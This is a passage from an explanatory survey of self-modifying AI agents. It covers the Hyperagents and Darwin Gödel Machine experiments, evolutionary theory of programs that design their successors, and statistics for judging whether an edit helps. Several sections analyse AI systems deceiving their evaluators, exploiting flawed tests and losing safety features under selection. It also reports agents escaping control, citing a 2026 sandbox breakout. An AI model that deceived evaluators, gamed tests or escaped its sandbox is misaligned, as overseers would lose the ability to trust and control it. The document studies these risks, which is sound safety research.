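The overlap between solving tasks and self-modification disappears outside coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, has no reason to get better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extend the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks where the overlap is missing. (Jenny Zhang is a lead author of both papers.)

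A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent solves the problems, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a separate model with a fixed prompt proposes each change. A hyperagent's initial meta agent gets little more than the archive, the earlier test results and an instruction to modify any part of the code. Its descendants can change how they use the archive and results. The language model, the test tasks, the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

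The researchers evolved hyperagents on two kinds of task at once. One was to read a machine learning paper and predict whether a conference accepted it. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During evolution the robot had to walk forward. In the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it can do better by jumping than by standing tall.

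They compared the system with versions that kept the initial meta agent or had no archive, with the original Darwin Gödel Machine, and with a copy whose fixed prompt they had rewritten for these tasks. The scores are medians over five runs on held-out tasks, from 0 to 1 for paper review:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
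| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, initial meta agent makes every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, rewritten prompt | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents roughly matched the version that people had adapted by hand, which had a rewritten prompt, and did significantly better than all the others. They scored 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, although they began from a weaker agent.

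The initial agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, which makes the gains look larger than they are. An agent that accepted nearly every paper was right about 49% of the time, so fixing the format accounts for roughly 0.5 of the gain and learning to judge papers accounts for the remaining 0.2.

#### Measuring the ability to improve

A high task score still does not show that the meta agent has become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues measure this directly. They freeze a meta agent, let it produce up to k new task agents from a given starting point, and calculate

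imp@k = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent.

They set k at 50 and used a task that had played no part in the evolution, grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They then transferred the meta agent, the task agent or both from the earlier hyperagent runs:

| Transferred | Median improvement after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
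| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. If we calculate Shapley values from these medians, the meta agent gets 0.575 of the 0.63 and the task agent gets 0.055. Agents transferred from the Darwin Gödel Machine with the rewritten prompt produced no improvement.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an improvement procedure can itself improve, because the experiment holds everything else constant. It is less clear what the meta agents had learned. Some had added a log of each generation's scores and a file of notes on which changes had helped. According to one note, the reviewer in generation 55 was accurate but too harsh, and a later correction made it accept 94% of papers. Such records help with credit assignment because the next edit can build on what worked.

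But the initial grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, just as in paper review. The transferred meta agents came from lineages that had already solved that problem, so part of their advantage may be that they were better at noticing and fixing it. A test that began with an agent that already formatted its answers correctly would give a better idea of how general their ability is.

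The advantage also seems to be mainly speed. After the whole system had evolved on the grading task for 200 rounds, it reached 0.64 when started from the transferred hyperagents and 0.61 when started from the initial one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all the settings tested.

#### Which ancestor to transfer

To choose the agents for transfer, the researchers looked at descendants rather than at the agent's own score. Each candidate received a growth score,

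G(i) = average over descendants j of (α<sub>j</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>) × 0.6<sup>d</sup>,

where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. A gain in a child counts for 60% of its size, and a gain in a grandchild for 36%. In the earlier example, A's children scored 0.3 and 0.4 below their parent, so its growth score is −0.21. B's scored 0.2 and 0.3 above theirs, which gives +0.15. (In the experiments an agent needed at least three descendants to qualify.)

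The discount deals with the problem of distant descendants, but subtracting the ancestor's score introduces another problem. If B's true pass rate is 60% but it passes only four of its ten tests by bad luck, its children will seem to have improved on it, even though most of the apparent improvement is due to B's low score. Using the clade's pass rate instead would make B look worse for the same bad luck.

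During evolution, hyperagents get no credit for how well their descendants perform. The system chooses parents by their own task scores and number of children, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A better meta agent can therefore spread only if its lineage also scores well on the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from a random choice. In all five runs, the agents soon wrote rules that combine an agent's score with a bonus for having few children, similar to the standard Upper Confidence Bound method. The average score over the two kinds of task was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the evolved rules and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Some evolved rules added bonuses for diversity or recency, but the ones the researchers describe still start from the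 agent's own score.

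## What does selection favour in the long run when programs design their successors?

Some programs leave more descendants than others, whatever rule a system uses for choosing parents. Over many generations, the makeup of the population depends on which programs reproduce and how their successors differ from them. Biologists have had a mathematical theory of this for about a century, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts it to programs that write their own successors.

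### The Price equation

The basic tool is an equation George Price worked out in the early 1970s. It tracks the population average of any quantity z we can measure in each program, such as its score or code length. Program *n* makes up a share x<sub>n</sub> of the population. Its relative fitness w<sub>n</sub> is its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness, so w always averages 1.

After one round of reproduction, the offspring of program *n* make up a share x<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n</sub> of the population. If their average value is z′<sub>n</sub>, the mean of z has changed by

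Δz̄ = Σ x<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n</sub>z′<sub>n</sub> − Σ x<sub>n</sub>z<sub>n</sub>.

We can split z′<sub>n</sub> into the parent's value z<sub>n</sub> and the difference between parent and offspring:

Δz̄ = [Σ x<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n</sub>z<sub>n</sub> − Σ x<sub>n</sub>z<sub>n</sub>] + Σ x<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n</sub>(z′<sub>n</sub> − z<sub>n</sub>).

Because w averages 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of w and z. This gives the Price equation:

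Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + Σ x<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n</sub>(z′<sub>n</sub> − z<sub>n</sub>).

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of transmission, meaning any change in z between parent and offspring.

Suppose three equally common programs have fitness 1, 2 and 3, and let z be fitness itself. The mean is 2. Out of every six offspring, one comes from the first program, two from the second and three from the third. If they are exact copies, the new mean is (1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or 2.33. But if every successor's fitness is 0.5 lower than its parent's, the mean falls to 1.83, because selection adds 0.33 and the programs' own edits subtract 0.5.

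In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the average change per edit that Rong He measured is roughly the transmission term.

The covariance term also includes hitchhiking. If only the program with fitness 3 happens to write long log files, the share of programs that write them rises from a third to a half, whether or not the log files contribute to its fitness.

### Fisher's theorem and the survival of the flattest

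Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, is the case without mutation. The transmission term disappears, and the covariance of relative fitness with fitness is the variance divided by the mean:

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄ ≥ 0.

In the example, dividing the variance of 2/3 by the mean of 2 gives the gain of 0.33. The mean then rises to 2.57, 2.72 and so on towards 3, but never exceeds it. The theorem guarantees steady progress only in a population that produces no new variants, and such a population cannot outperform its best original member.

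With mutation, the fittest type may not win. If fitness is the height of a landscape in which similar genomes lie close together, a type on a tall, narrow peak leaves many offspring, but most of them mutate off the peak. A type on a lower, broader peak leaves fewer offspring, but nearly all of them stay fit, so it can outcompete the first. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

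Harris derives the growth rate for a peak with the shape of a bell curve:

λ = f<sub>max</sub> × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]<sup>d/2</sup>,

where f<sub>max</sub> is the height of the peak, *d* is the number of dimensions in which genomes vary, and ν is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. With two dimensions, a peak of height 3 that is only as wide as one mutation has a growth rate of 1.15. A peak of height 2 that is ten times as wide as a mutation has a growth rate of 1.81 and takes over.

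A finely tuned scaffold that stops working after almost any edit is like the narrow peak. This fragility is a problem in existing systems, since only about half the children in the Darwin Gödel Machine could still edit code. However, the formula assumes that mutations are random and that each is as likely as its reverse. A program that rewrites itself deliberately can make large changes in one direction, so Harris replaces the landscape with a tree.

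### Harris's tree of programs

Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might write, each with some probability. The tree is infinite because the number of possible programs is practically unlimited. The population only moves outwards, so if a program writes a copy of itself, the copy counts as a new point.

In this model, humans set each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing resources they give to its descendants. They might base it on objective tests or on their own judgement. They do not control which successors a program writes, because the program's code determines that.

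Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program can write only one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, the population always consists of a single type. Selection then has no variation to act on, and fitness falls towards zero. An intelligent program might write a worse successor by mistake, or because a temporary loss can be a necessary step towards a better design.

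#### The lineage exponent

Long-run success depends on a program's whole lineage of descendants. Suppose program X has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program Y has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. Starting from one unit of each, their lineages grow like this:

| Generations later | X's lineage | Y's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
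| 10 | 3 | 512 |

Harris defines the lineage exponent of program *n* as its lineage's average growth factor per generation in the long run:

g<sub>n</sub> = lim<sub>s→∞</sub> Z<sub>n</sub>(s)<sup>1/s</sup>,

where Z<sub>n</sub>(s) is the size of the lineage after *s* generations. It is 1 for X and 2 for Y. (Clade metaproductivity is a relative of this measure for a finite budget, though it considers only the best program at the end of the search.)

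The exponent uses the ordinary average of fitness within each generation and the geometric mean across generations. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 therefore grows by a factor of 4 every two generations, or 2 per generation. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 outgrows it, even though the alternating lineage has a higher ordinary average of 2.5.

A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's offspring also belong to the ancestor's lineage. In the long run, any branch whose exponent falls below the highest in the tree shrinks to a vanishing share of the population.

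Selection can take a very long time to remove the worse branches. In one of Harris's examples, every program has one slightly better and one slightly worse child, and the differences halve with each generation. A branch that first takes the worse child at the tenth step has an exponent of 1.998 instead of 2. It will die out, but its better sibling needs roughly 700 generations to double its advantage, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds.

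### When fitness must rise

Harris first considers a mild condition: every program has at least some fixed probability η of writing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run growth rate is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness. This lower bound is low (0.3 when η = 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 3), and mean fitness may still rise and fall forever.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further locked copies. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper bound, the population's mean fitness converges to f*, the highest reachable value, so nearly all programs end up with fitness close to f*.

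The proof compares two groups. Suppose f* is 3, η is 0.1, and the threshold is just below the maximum, say 2.9. One group contains all locked copies with fitness above 2.9, and the other contains everything else.

1. Some reachable program has fitness above 2.9, say 2.95. Its locked copies multiply by 2.95 in every generation.
2. The rest of the population multiplies by at most 2.9. Programs with fitness up to 2.9 obviously cannot do better than that. An unlocked program with higher fitness sends at least a tenth of its offspring into the locked group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to its own group.
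3. The locked group therefore takes over, and the mean fitness is eventually at least 2.9.

The same argument works for any threshold between 2.7 and 3, so the mean must approach 3.

An archive has a similar effect to locking, because it keeps a copy of each good program whatever its children are like. This fits the Darwin Gödel Machine's poor result without an archive. Under the theorem, however, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so nearly every program at any late time has stopped modifying itself, although newer and better locked copies can keep replacing older ones.

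The "reachable" programs also include extremely unlikely ones. The model treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing makes up a billionth of the population from the start and can grow from there. In an archive of 80 agents, such a program will almost certainly never appear. The theorem describes where selection leads with unlimited time and an unlimited population, but it doesn't estimate how close a real run will come.

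#### Fitness and usefulness

High fitness is good for people only if fit programs are useful. Harris lets programs of equal fitness differ in usefulness, and writes μ(f) for the average usefulness of programs with fitness f. If μ is continuous and bounded, expected usefulness converges to μ(f*), where f* is the highest fitness. Suppose the score tracks usefulness well among ordinary programs but badly among extreme ones. The population will end up among the extreme ones, so developers can infer little about how useful the eventual programs will be from the good correlation they saw at the beginning.

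The result also fails when a single bad program can do unlimited damage, because convergence still allows a few unfit programs in every generation. If fitness has no upper bound, there may be many unfit programs. A new program can be so successful that its offspring far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring can have zero fitness. Harris therefore suggests that developers keep fitness bounded. Systems that select on a benchmark usually do this already, since no program can solve more than 100% of the tasks.

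### Capability and deception

Harris then supposes that people judge the programs and that a program can raise its fitness in two ways, by being more capable or by deceiving the people who evaluate it:

f = f<sub>C</sub> + f<sub>D</sub>.

If capability and deception evolve independently, η-locking holds and fitness is bounded, then both f<sub>C</sub> and f<sub>D</sub> converge to their highest reachable values. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, the highest total is 12, and only a program with the maximum of both reaches it. Locking forces the population towards the highest total, and therefore towards the maximum of each part.

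When an honest program and a deceptive one both have a capability of 10, the deceptive program's lineage grows 1.2 times as fast per generation. If the two lineages start at equal size, the deceptive one is six times as large after ten generations and 38 times as large after twenty. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the programs having any wish to deceive.

The conclusion does not depend on fitness being a sum. It holds as long as more deception always means more descendants, whatever the program's capability. If deception multiplied the score instead of adding to it, for example, the best program would still have the maximum capability and the maximum deception.

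That can fail if evaluators catch deceptive programs. If they remove a deceptive program's offspring with probability *q*, its fitness is 12 × (1 − *q*), which is below the honest programs' 10 when *q* is more than one in six. But this calculation assumes that all deception is equally easy to catch. If some deceptive programs are hard enough to detect that they escape the penalty, selection will favour them over both the more easily caught ones and the honest programs.

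The model's most doubtful assumption is independence, meaning that a program's capability has no effect on how deceptive its successors are. In reality, a more capable program would presumably be better at working out what its evaluators want to see, which would make the problem worse. There may also be a trade-off, because code and computing time used for looking good are not available for the task. If each unit of deception reduces capability by more than one unit, the total of the two is highest with no deception. If the reduction is smaller, selection will favour more deception even though capability falls.

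An upper bound on the score can also weaken the pressure towards deception, because an agent that honestly solves every task in a benchmark gains nothing by cheating. But if the maximum score is 10, a program with a capability of 8 and a deception of 2 scores the same as an honest program with a capability of 10, so selection does not favour the honest one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition can produce deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied language-model agents that revised their own strategies through repeated competition, and compared unguided agents with agents steered towards honesty or deception. The unguided agents drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed. They also developed rationalisations that reconciled this behaviour with their safety training. The result agrees with the direction of Harris's prediction, but does not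 test his claim that capability and deception both reach their maximum.

#### Would automated scoring help?

Harris suggests basing fitness on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. If no person's opinion affects the score, programs gain no extra descendants by misleading people. He concedes that reward hacking would remain.

That concession is larger than it sounds. We can replace "deceiving the evaluators" with "exploiting flaws in the test" everywhere in his argument, and the mathematics does not change. Selection would then maximise capability and the exploitation of the test together. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an exploit in an agent's design passes to every descendant, whereas an exploit by a single agent ends with that agent. (It also warns that selection may remove safety features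 irreversibly if they lower the score. An archive makes this less likely, provided that someone notices and goes back to an earlier agent.)

Automated scoring may still be the better choice, because a program that has learned to exploit a bug in one test suite may be harmless elsewhere, while one that has learned to mislead people could use that skill on whoever supervises it later.

However, few useful tasks have a purely objective score. If a language model grades the answers, a program can raise its score by writing answers that merely sound right, and many of these would also convince a person. People also decide when to repair a test, and if they repair only the flaws they notice, programs with unnoticed exploits keep their advantage. Human judgement then affects selection again, but more slowly. Harris's model leaves out this effect because its fitness function never changes.

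### Faster search towards the wrong target

In Harris's model, selection pushes the population towards whatever the evaluator rewards. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how fast a population gets there, and what happens if the programs use an inaccurate evaluator to guide their search while selection depends on real outcomes.

One model has two actions and two environmental states. One action succeeds only in the first state and the other only in the second. All members of a generation face the same state. If the first action succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage that always chose it would die out as soon as the other state occurred. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 60% of its members choose the first action and 40% the second.

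In general, if the first action succeeds with probability *p* and a lineage chooses it with probability *f*, the best choice is *f* = *p*. Any other choice slows growth by

R<sub>p</sub>(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

Lo and Zhao call this loss the growth regret, and it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the right probability is 0.6 and a lineage uses 0.4, the growth regret is 0.081, so the lineage's growth factor per generation is about 8% lower than it could be.

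They then suppose that the environment changes and the right probability moves from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already uses 0.6, and the rest use 0.4. The population can adapt in three ways:

- Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage. The population adapts only as the lineage that already uses 0.6 outgrows the other.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, members of the other lineage also learn, and their offspring inherit the result. In the main example, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap.
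- Under agent-directed evolution, a program also creates several variants of itself before it learns. An evaluator picks the best one. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it in the example, and the program decides how many variants to try.

The average number of generations needed to reduce the population's growth regret, over 200,000 simulated runs, was:

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
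|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a rare lineage to become common. Whether Lamarckian evolution is faster depends on how good the learning is. If each generation closed only a hundredth of the gap, Lamarckian evolution would need 223 generations to reach 1%, more than Darwinian evolution does. Its large speed advantage also depends on the model's assumption that every variant moves toward the target, whereas a typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs broke almost as many tasks as it repaired.

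#### When the target is wrong

Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.8, although the right probability is still 0.6. Search and learning now move the program's behaviour from 0.4 towards 0.8:

| Program's behaviour | Regret according to the evaluator | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.335 | 0.081 |
| 0.6 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.105 |

The evaluator's figure improves all the way. The true regret falls to zero, then rises again, and ends up higher than it was at the start. Lo and Zhao prove that the program approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would approach the right one, and that more variants only make it arrive sooner. More search cannot reduce the final error, because every variant is judged by the same mistaken standard. (A wrong target may still be an improvement. With a target of 0.55, the program would end up with a true regret of only 0.005,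 far less than it started with.)

The population can recover in their model because selection depends on real success in the environment, not on the evaluator. The lineage that has used 0.6 all along eventually outgrows the misled one. But when the wrong target is 0.55, the 0.6 lineage's advantage is so small that it would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. The misled program typically gets 98% of the way to the wrong target in about ten generations.

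Most of the systems described so far lack this rescue. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the benchmark guides the edits and also largely determines which agents reproduce, so nothing else favours the agents that are really better. To recover, the population would need selection that depends on independent evidence, such as results from actual use, and a lineage that had kept the right behaviour.

Lo and Zhao's model leaves out the central feature of self-modification, because the quality of learning, the range of variants, the amount of search and the evaluator stay the same across generations. Lo and Zhao point out that improvements to the search could speed up adaptation further, whether or not the target is right.

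### Does evolutionary reasoning apply to AI at all?

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and tend to make them selfish. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and offspring inherit the characteristics responsible. These conditions don't require DNA, and AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three. Animals evolve altruism mainly towards relatives or others who can return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither reason for altruism will hold between people and far more capable AI systems. The systems that spread would then be those that look after themselves, and they could evolve far faster than any organism.

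In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are only a minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit only from their parents and differ from them in small, undirected ways. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from one another's systems, make large changes and can partly predict what each change will do.

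Boudry and Friederich think the best comparison is domestication. Dog breeders control which dogs reproduce and, as an article published by Human Progress explains, select against aggression towards humans. Even intense competition between breeders need not make dogs more aggressive. By the same reasoning, companies that compete for customers may favour obedient AI systems. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision.

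The argument about directed change is weaker than the argument about domestication. Harris's programs design their successors in one direction and in large steps, and selection still favours deception if deception raises fitness. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that directed change also makes adaptation faster. So a process can be less Darwinian without being safer. Borrowing between lineages is a better objection to Harris in particular, because his tree does not allow for it and the Mendel Gödel Machine already adapts behaviour from one lineage to another.

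In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does, and argue that the first can turn into the second. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports that they expect any imperfect control over reproduction to select for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

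Maarten Boudry replied that current systems are firmly in the breeder category. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he counts even automated cycles of variation and selection as domestication, because people choose the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. But in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. He finds it a more solid reason for concern than the argument that any intelligent system will seek to preserve itself to achieve its goals.

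Müller and colleagues answered that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, because nobody will understand their inner workings. Boudry accepts this in *What Does AI Want?* but replies that people bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

Dog breeders lived with their dogs and saw how they behaved, but in a self-modifying population a test suite does the selecting, and it measures only a few things. Control over reproduction protects people only as far as they can recognise what they are selecting. Harris's deception result also assumes that people control fitness throughout, so it describes a domesticated population.

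Müller and colleagues also said that deception already emerges from training. Boudry thinks this only looks like deception. In biology, a deceiver gains something at another's expense, which makes its genes more common. A deployed language model gains no descendants by misleading a user, so he thinks it has no interests that deception could serve.

Boudry's point that the feedback loop is missing is reasonable for a chatbot whose weights stay fixed, but not for a population in which the score decides which agents reproduce. If an agent raises its score by misleading the evaluator, it gets more descendants, and they inherit the code that did it. Such agents would not necessarily want power or resist being switched off, since selection favours only what raises the score in that particular setting.

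Commenters on Boudry's essay objected that agents are already pursuing goals over longer periods, and pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a sandbox in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack shows that developers can lose control of what their agents do, but evolution in the wild would also require agents that copy themselves, vary and compete for many generations without human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks it would be very hard to predict which of them would cause trouble.

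## How much evidence shows that a modification is an improvement?

A program can earn credit it does not deserve even if it never cheats and every test is sound, because each score is partly luck. Suppose a system writes 20 variants of an agent, each of which would solve exactly 50% of tasks in the long run, and tries each one on 60 tasks. A single score then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065,

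or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the best variant will typically show about 62%. A system that keeps it records a gain of 12 points, although nothing has improved.

This is the winner's curse. It gets worse with more candidates because there are more chances for a lucky score, so with 100 variants the best would score about 66%. Testing each variant on more tasks reduces the effect. If each of the 20 variants attempted 240 tasks, the best would score about 56%.

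Usually the variants do differ, and then picking the highest score does some good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a formula from animal and plant breeding to work out how much. The real share of the winner's lead over the average variant is

h² = s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the spread of the true pass rates and e is the standard error. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 20 will look about 13 points better than average and actually be about 2.4 points better.

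Comparing a child with its parent on the same tasks helps, because the tasks on which they get the same result cancel out. The standard error of the difference is then roughly √(q/n), where q is the share of the n tasks on which their results differ. For the typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, which changed the result on 13 of 58 tasks, that is about 6 points. The measured changes had a spread of only 7.2 points, so most of that spread could come from which tasks happened to be in the test. (Rong He's noise estimate of 3.3 points covers something narrower, the randomness of an agent's attempts at those same tasks.)

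### When the winner becomes a parent

The lucky 62% becomes the standard for the next round. Suppose a child has a true pass rate of 55%, a real improvement of 5 points. Its chance of beating 37 out of 60 is about 12%. Hu and Tang call this possible effect of a lucky score "lock-in". If the system tested the parent again, the child's chance of scoring higher would be about 68%. In a population, the lucky agent also gets extra children. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents, an agent that scored 62% has one and a half times the weight of an equally good agent that scored 50%.

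If an agent scored well because its attempts happened to succeed, its children do not inherit that luck, but they do inherit any habits that happen to suit these 60 tasks better than software issues in general. As long as the system uses the same 60 tasks, the children keep getting undeserved credit for those habits, and the population overfits because every round selects again for whatever suits those tasks.

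Hu and Tang tested small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking requests and solving school mathematics problems. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the system adopted the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items, which were not used for selection. When the system reused the same 16 items for selection, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

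Fresh tasks in every round would prevent this overfitting, but they do not help if most proposals are bad. In Hu and Tang's runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on the current instruction. Suppose every edit makes an agent 2 points worse and the standard error is 6 points. A system that accepts any measured gain would accept 37% of these edits and report an average gain of 4 points each time. After 20 rounds the agent would be about 15 points worse. (Hu and Tang saw such a decline in their exploratory runs, but not in the larger study they registered in advance.)

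The obvious response is to demand a larger gain. If the errors are independent and the average proposal has a true effect of μ, the best threshold for a single decision is

τ = −μ × e² / s².

If modifications change the true score by an average of μ = −2 points, with a standard deviation of s = 3, and measurement error has a standard deviation of e = 6, the system should accept only measured gains above 8 points. If modifications help on average, the threshold is below zero, and the system can benefit from accepting a child that scored slightly worse than its parent.

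Over whole runs, however, a rule of this kind did no better than accepting any measured gain. Choosing a winner on half the items and confirming it on the other half did no better either. Larger selection sets led to larger real gains in question classification but not in mathematics. Better evidence reliably made the reported scores more accurate but did not reliably produce better instructions. These were small models editing a single prompt, so the results may differ for agents that rewrite their code.

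### Spending tests where they matter

Testing every agent on hundreds of tasks is expensive, and most agents don't merit that much testing, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests in stages. After the initial 10 SWE-bench tasks and the set of 60, Zhang and colleagues give another 140 to agents that solve over 40% of the 60 and rank among the top two in the archive. They chose the threshold based on the noise in preliminary runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's Thompson sampling has a similar effect without fixed stages.

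Staged testing corrects much, but not all, of the winner's curse. If the lucky agent with 37 passes out of 60 solves half of the next 140 tasks, its total is 107 out of 200, or 53.5%. The first 60 tasks count towards that total, so luck still adds 3.5 points. Counting only the new tasks would remove this bias. Staged testing never corrects the opposite error, because an agent that does badly in an early stage gets no further tests. An agent with a true pass rate of 45% has about a one in four chance of missing the 40% threshold.

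The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the smaller set of Polyglot tasks used for selection but only 16.5 points, nearly a third less, on the full benchmark. The initial agent had scored about the same on both. Even the full benchmark includes the tasks used for selection.

Repeated runs also help, but it is easy to overrate them. Running the same 60 tasks four times reduces the noise in an agent's attempts, but if the agent happens to suit those tasks, the same advantage will appear in every run, and only new tasks can reveal it. Hu and Tang tested a check that takes little compute, in which both the original and the current program are scored on 64 items that the search never uses. This removes the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

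### What a guarantee can cover

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan et al., 2026) analyses agents that revise their own scaffolds and separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

If replacing any one test task and repeating the entire search would barely change the final agent's result on the replaced task, the agent's expected score on the test tasks is close to its expected score on new ones. These expected scores are averages over many possible runs, so the two scores can still be far apart in an individual run.

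Retention under a budget limits how much each edit may lower the agent's score on tasks it could already do. If the limit is 1 point per edit, 20 edits can lower the score by 20 points even though each stays within the limit. Repeated updates to medical prediction models can cause the same problem, which statisticians call "bio-creep".

High-probability acceptance is about the decision to adopt a particular edit. In each round the system fixes its candidates, draws m fresh tasks, and accepts a candidate only if its measured gain is greater than

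√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m),

where K is the number of candidates per round, T is the number of rounds and δ is the acceptable chance of any mistake in the whole run. With one candidate per round, 80 rounds and δ = 5%, accepting a measured gain of 10 points takes almost 1,500 fresh tasks. Over 80 rounds that is about 118,000, and SWE-bench Verified has 500.

The rule also uses only the average, so an edit that gains 10 points on half the tasks and loses 6 on the other half could pass. The rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) addresses this by requiring the lowest plausible gain to be large enough and, separately, the highest plausible degradation to be small enough.

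### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system can use any method to find a promising change. It then freezes the modified program and compares it with the current one on newly drawn tasks.

The system has a budget for errors, such as 5% for its entire life. Test number k may use

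α<sub>k</sub> = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)],

so the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. However many tests there are, the total never exceeds 5%. A failed test uses up its share too.

One version of the test works like a series of bets, starting with 1 unit of imaginary money. Each task that only the candidate solves multiplies the money by 1.2, and each task that only the current program solves multiplies it by 0.8. If the candidate is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check the total at planned points and stop early without raising the error rate. With α = 5%, it accepts the candidate when the money reaches 20, which takes 17 wins if there are no losses.

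Under these rules, the chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%. This guarantee holds only if tasks are drawn fairly after the system has frozen the candidate, the scoring rule stays the same throughout, and the programs cannot change the evaluator or the budget record. The system may still find no improvements. The guarantee covers only the chosen score, whereas the original Gödel machine's proof covers all future reward.

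Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that estimates integrals and can change how finely it divides them. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each acceptance rule:

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain on 8 sampled tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| A separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
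| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation clearly prevented mistakes here, but adding the lifetime budget to an ordinary 5% test made it less efficient and brought no benefit. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the simplest rule made no mistakes and did as well as the others.

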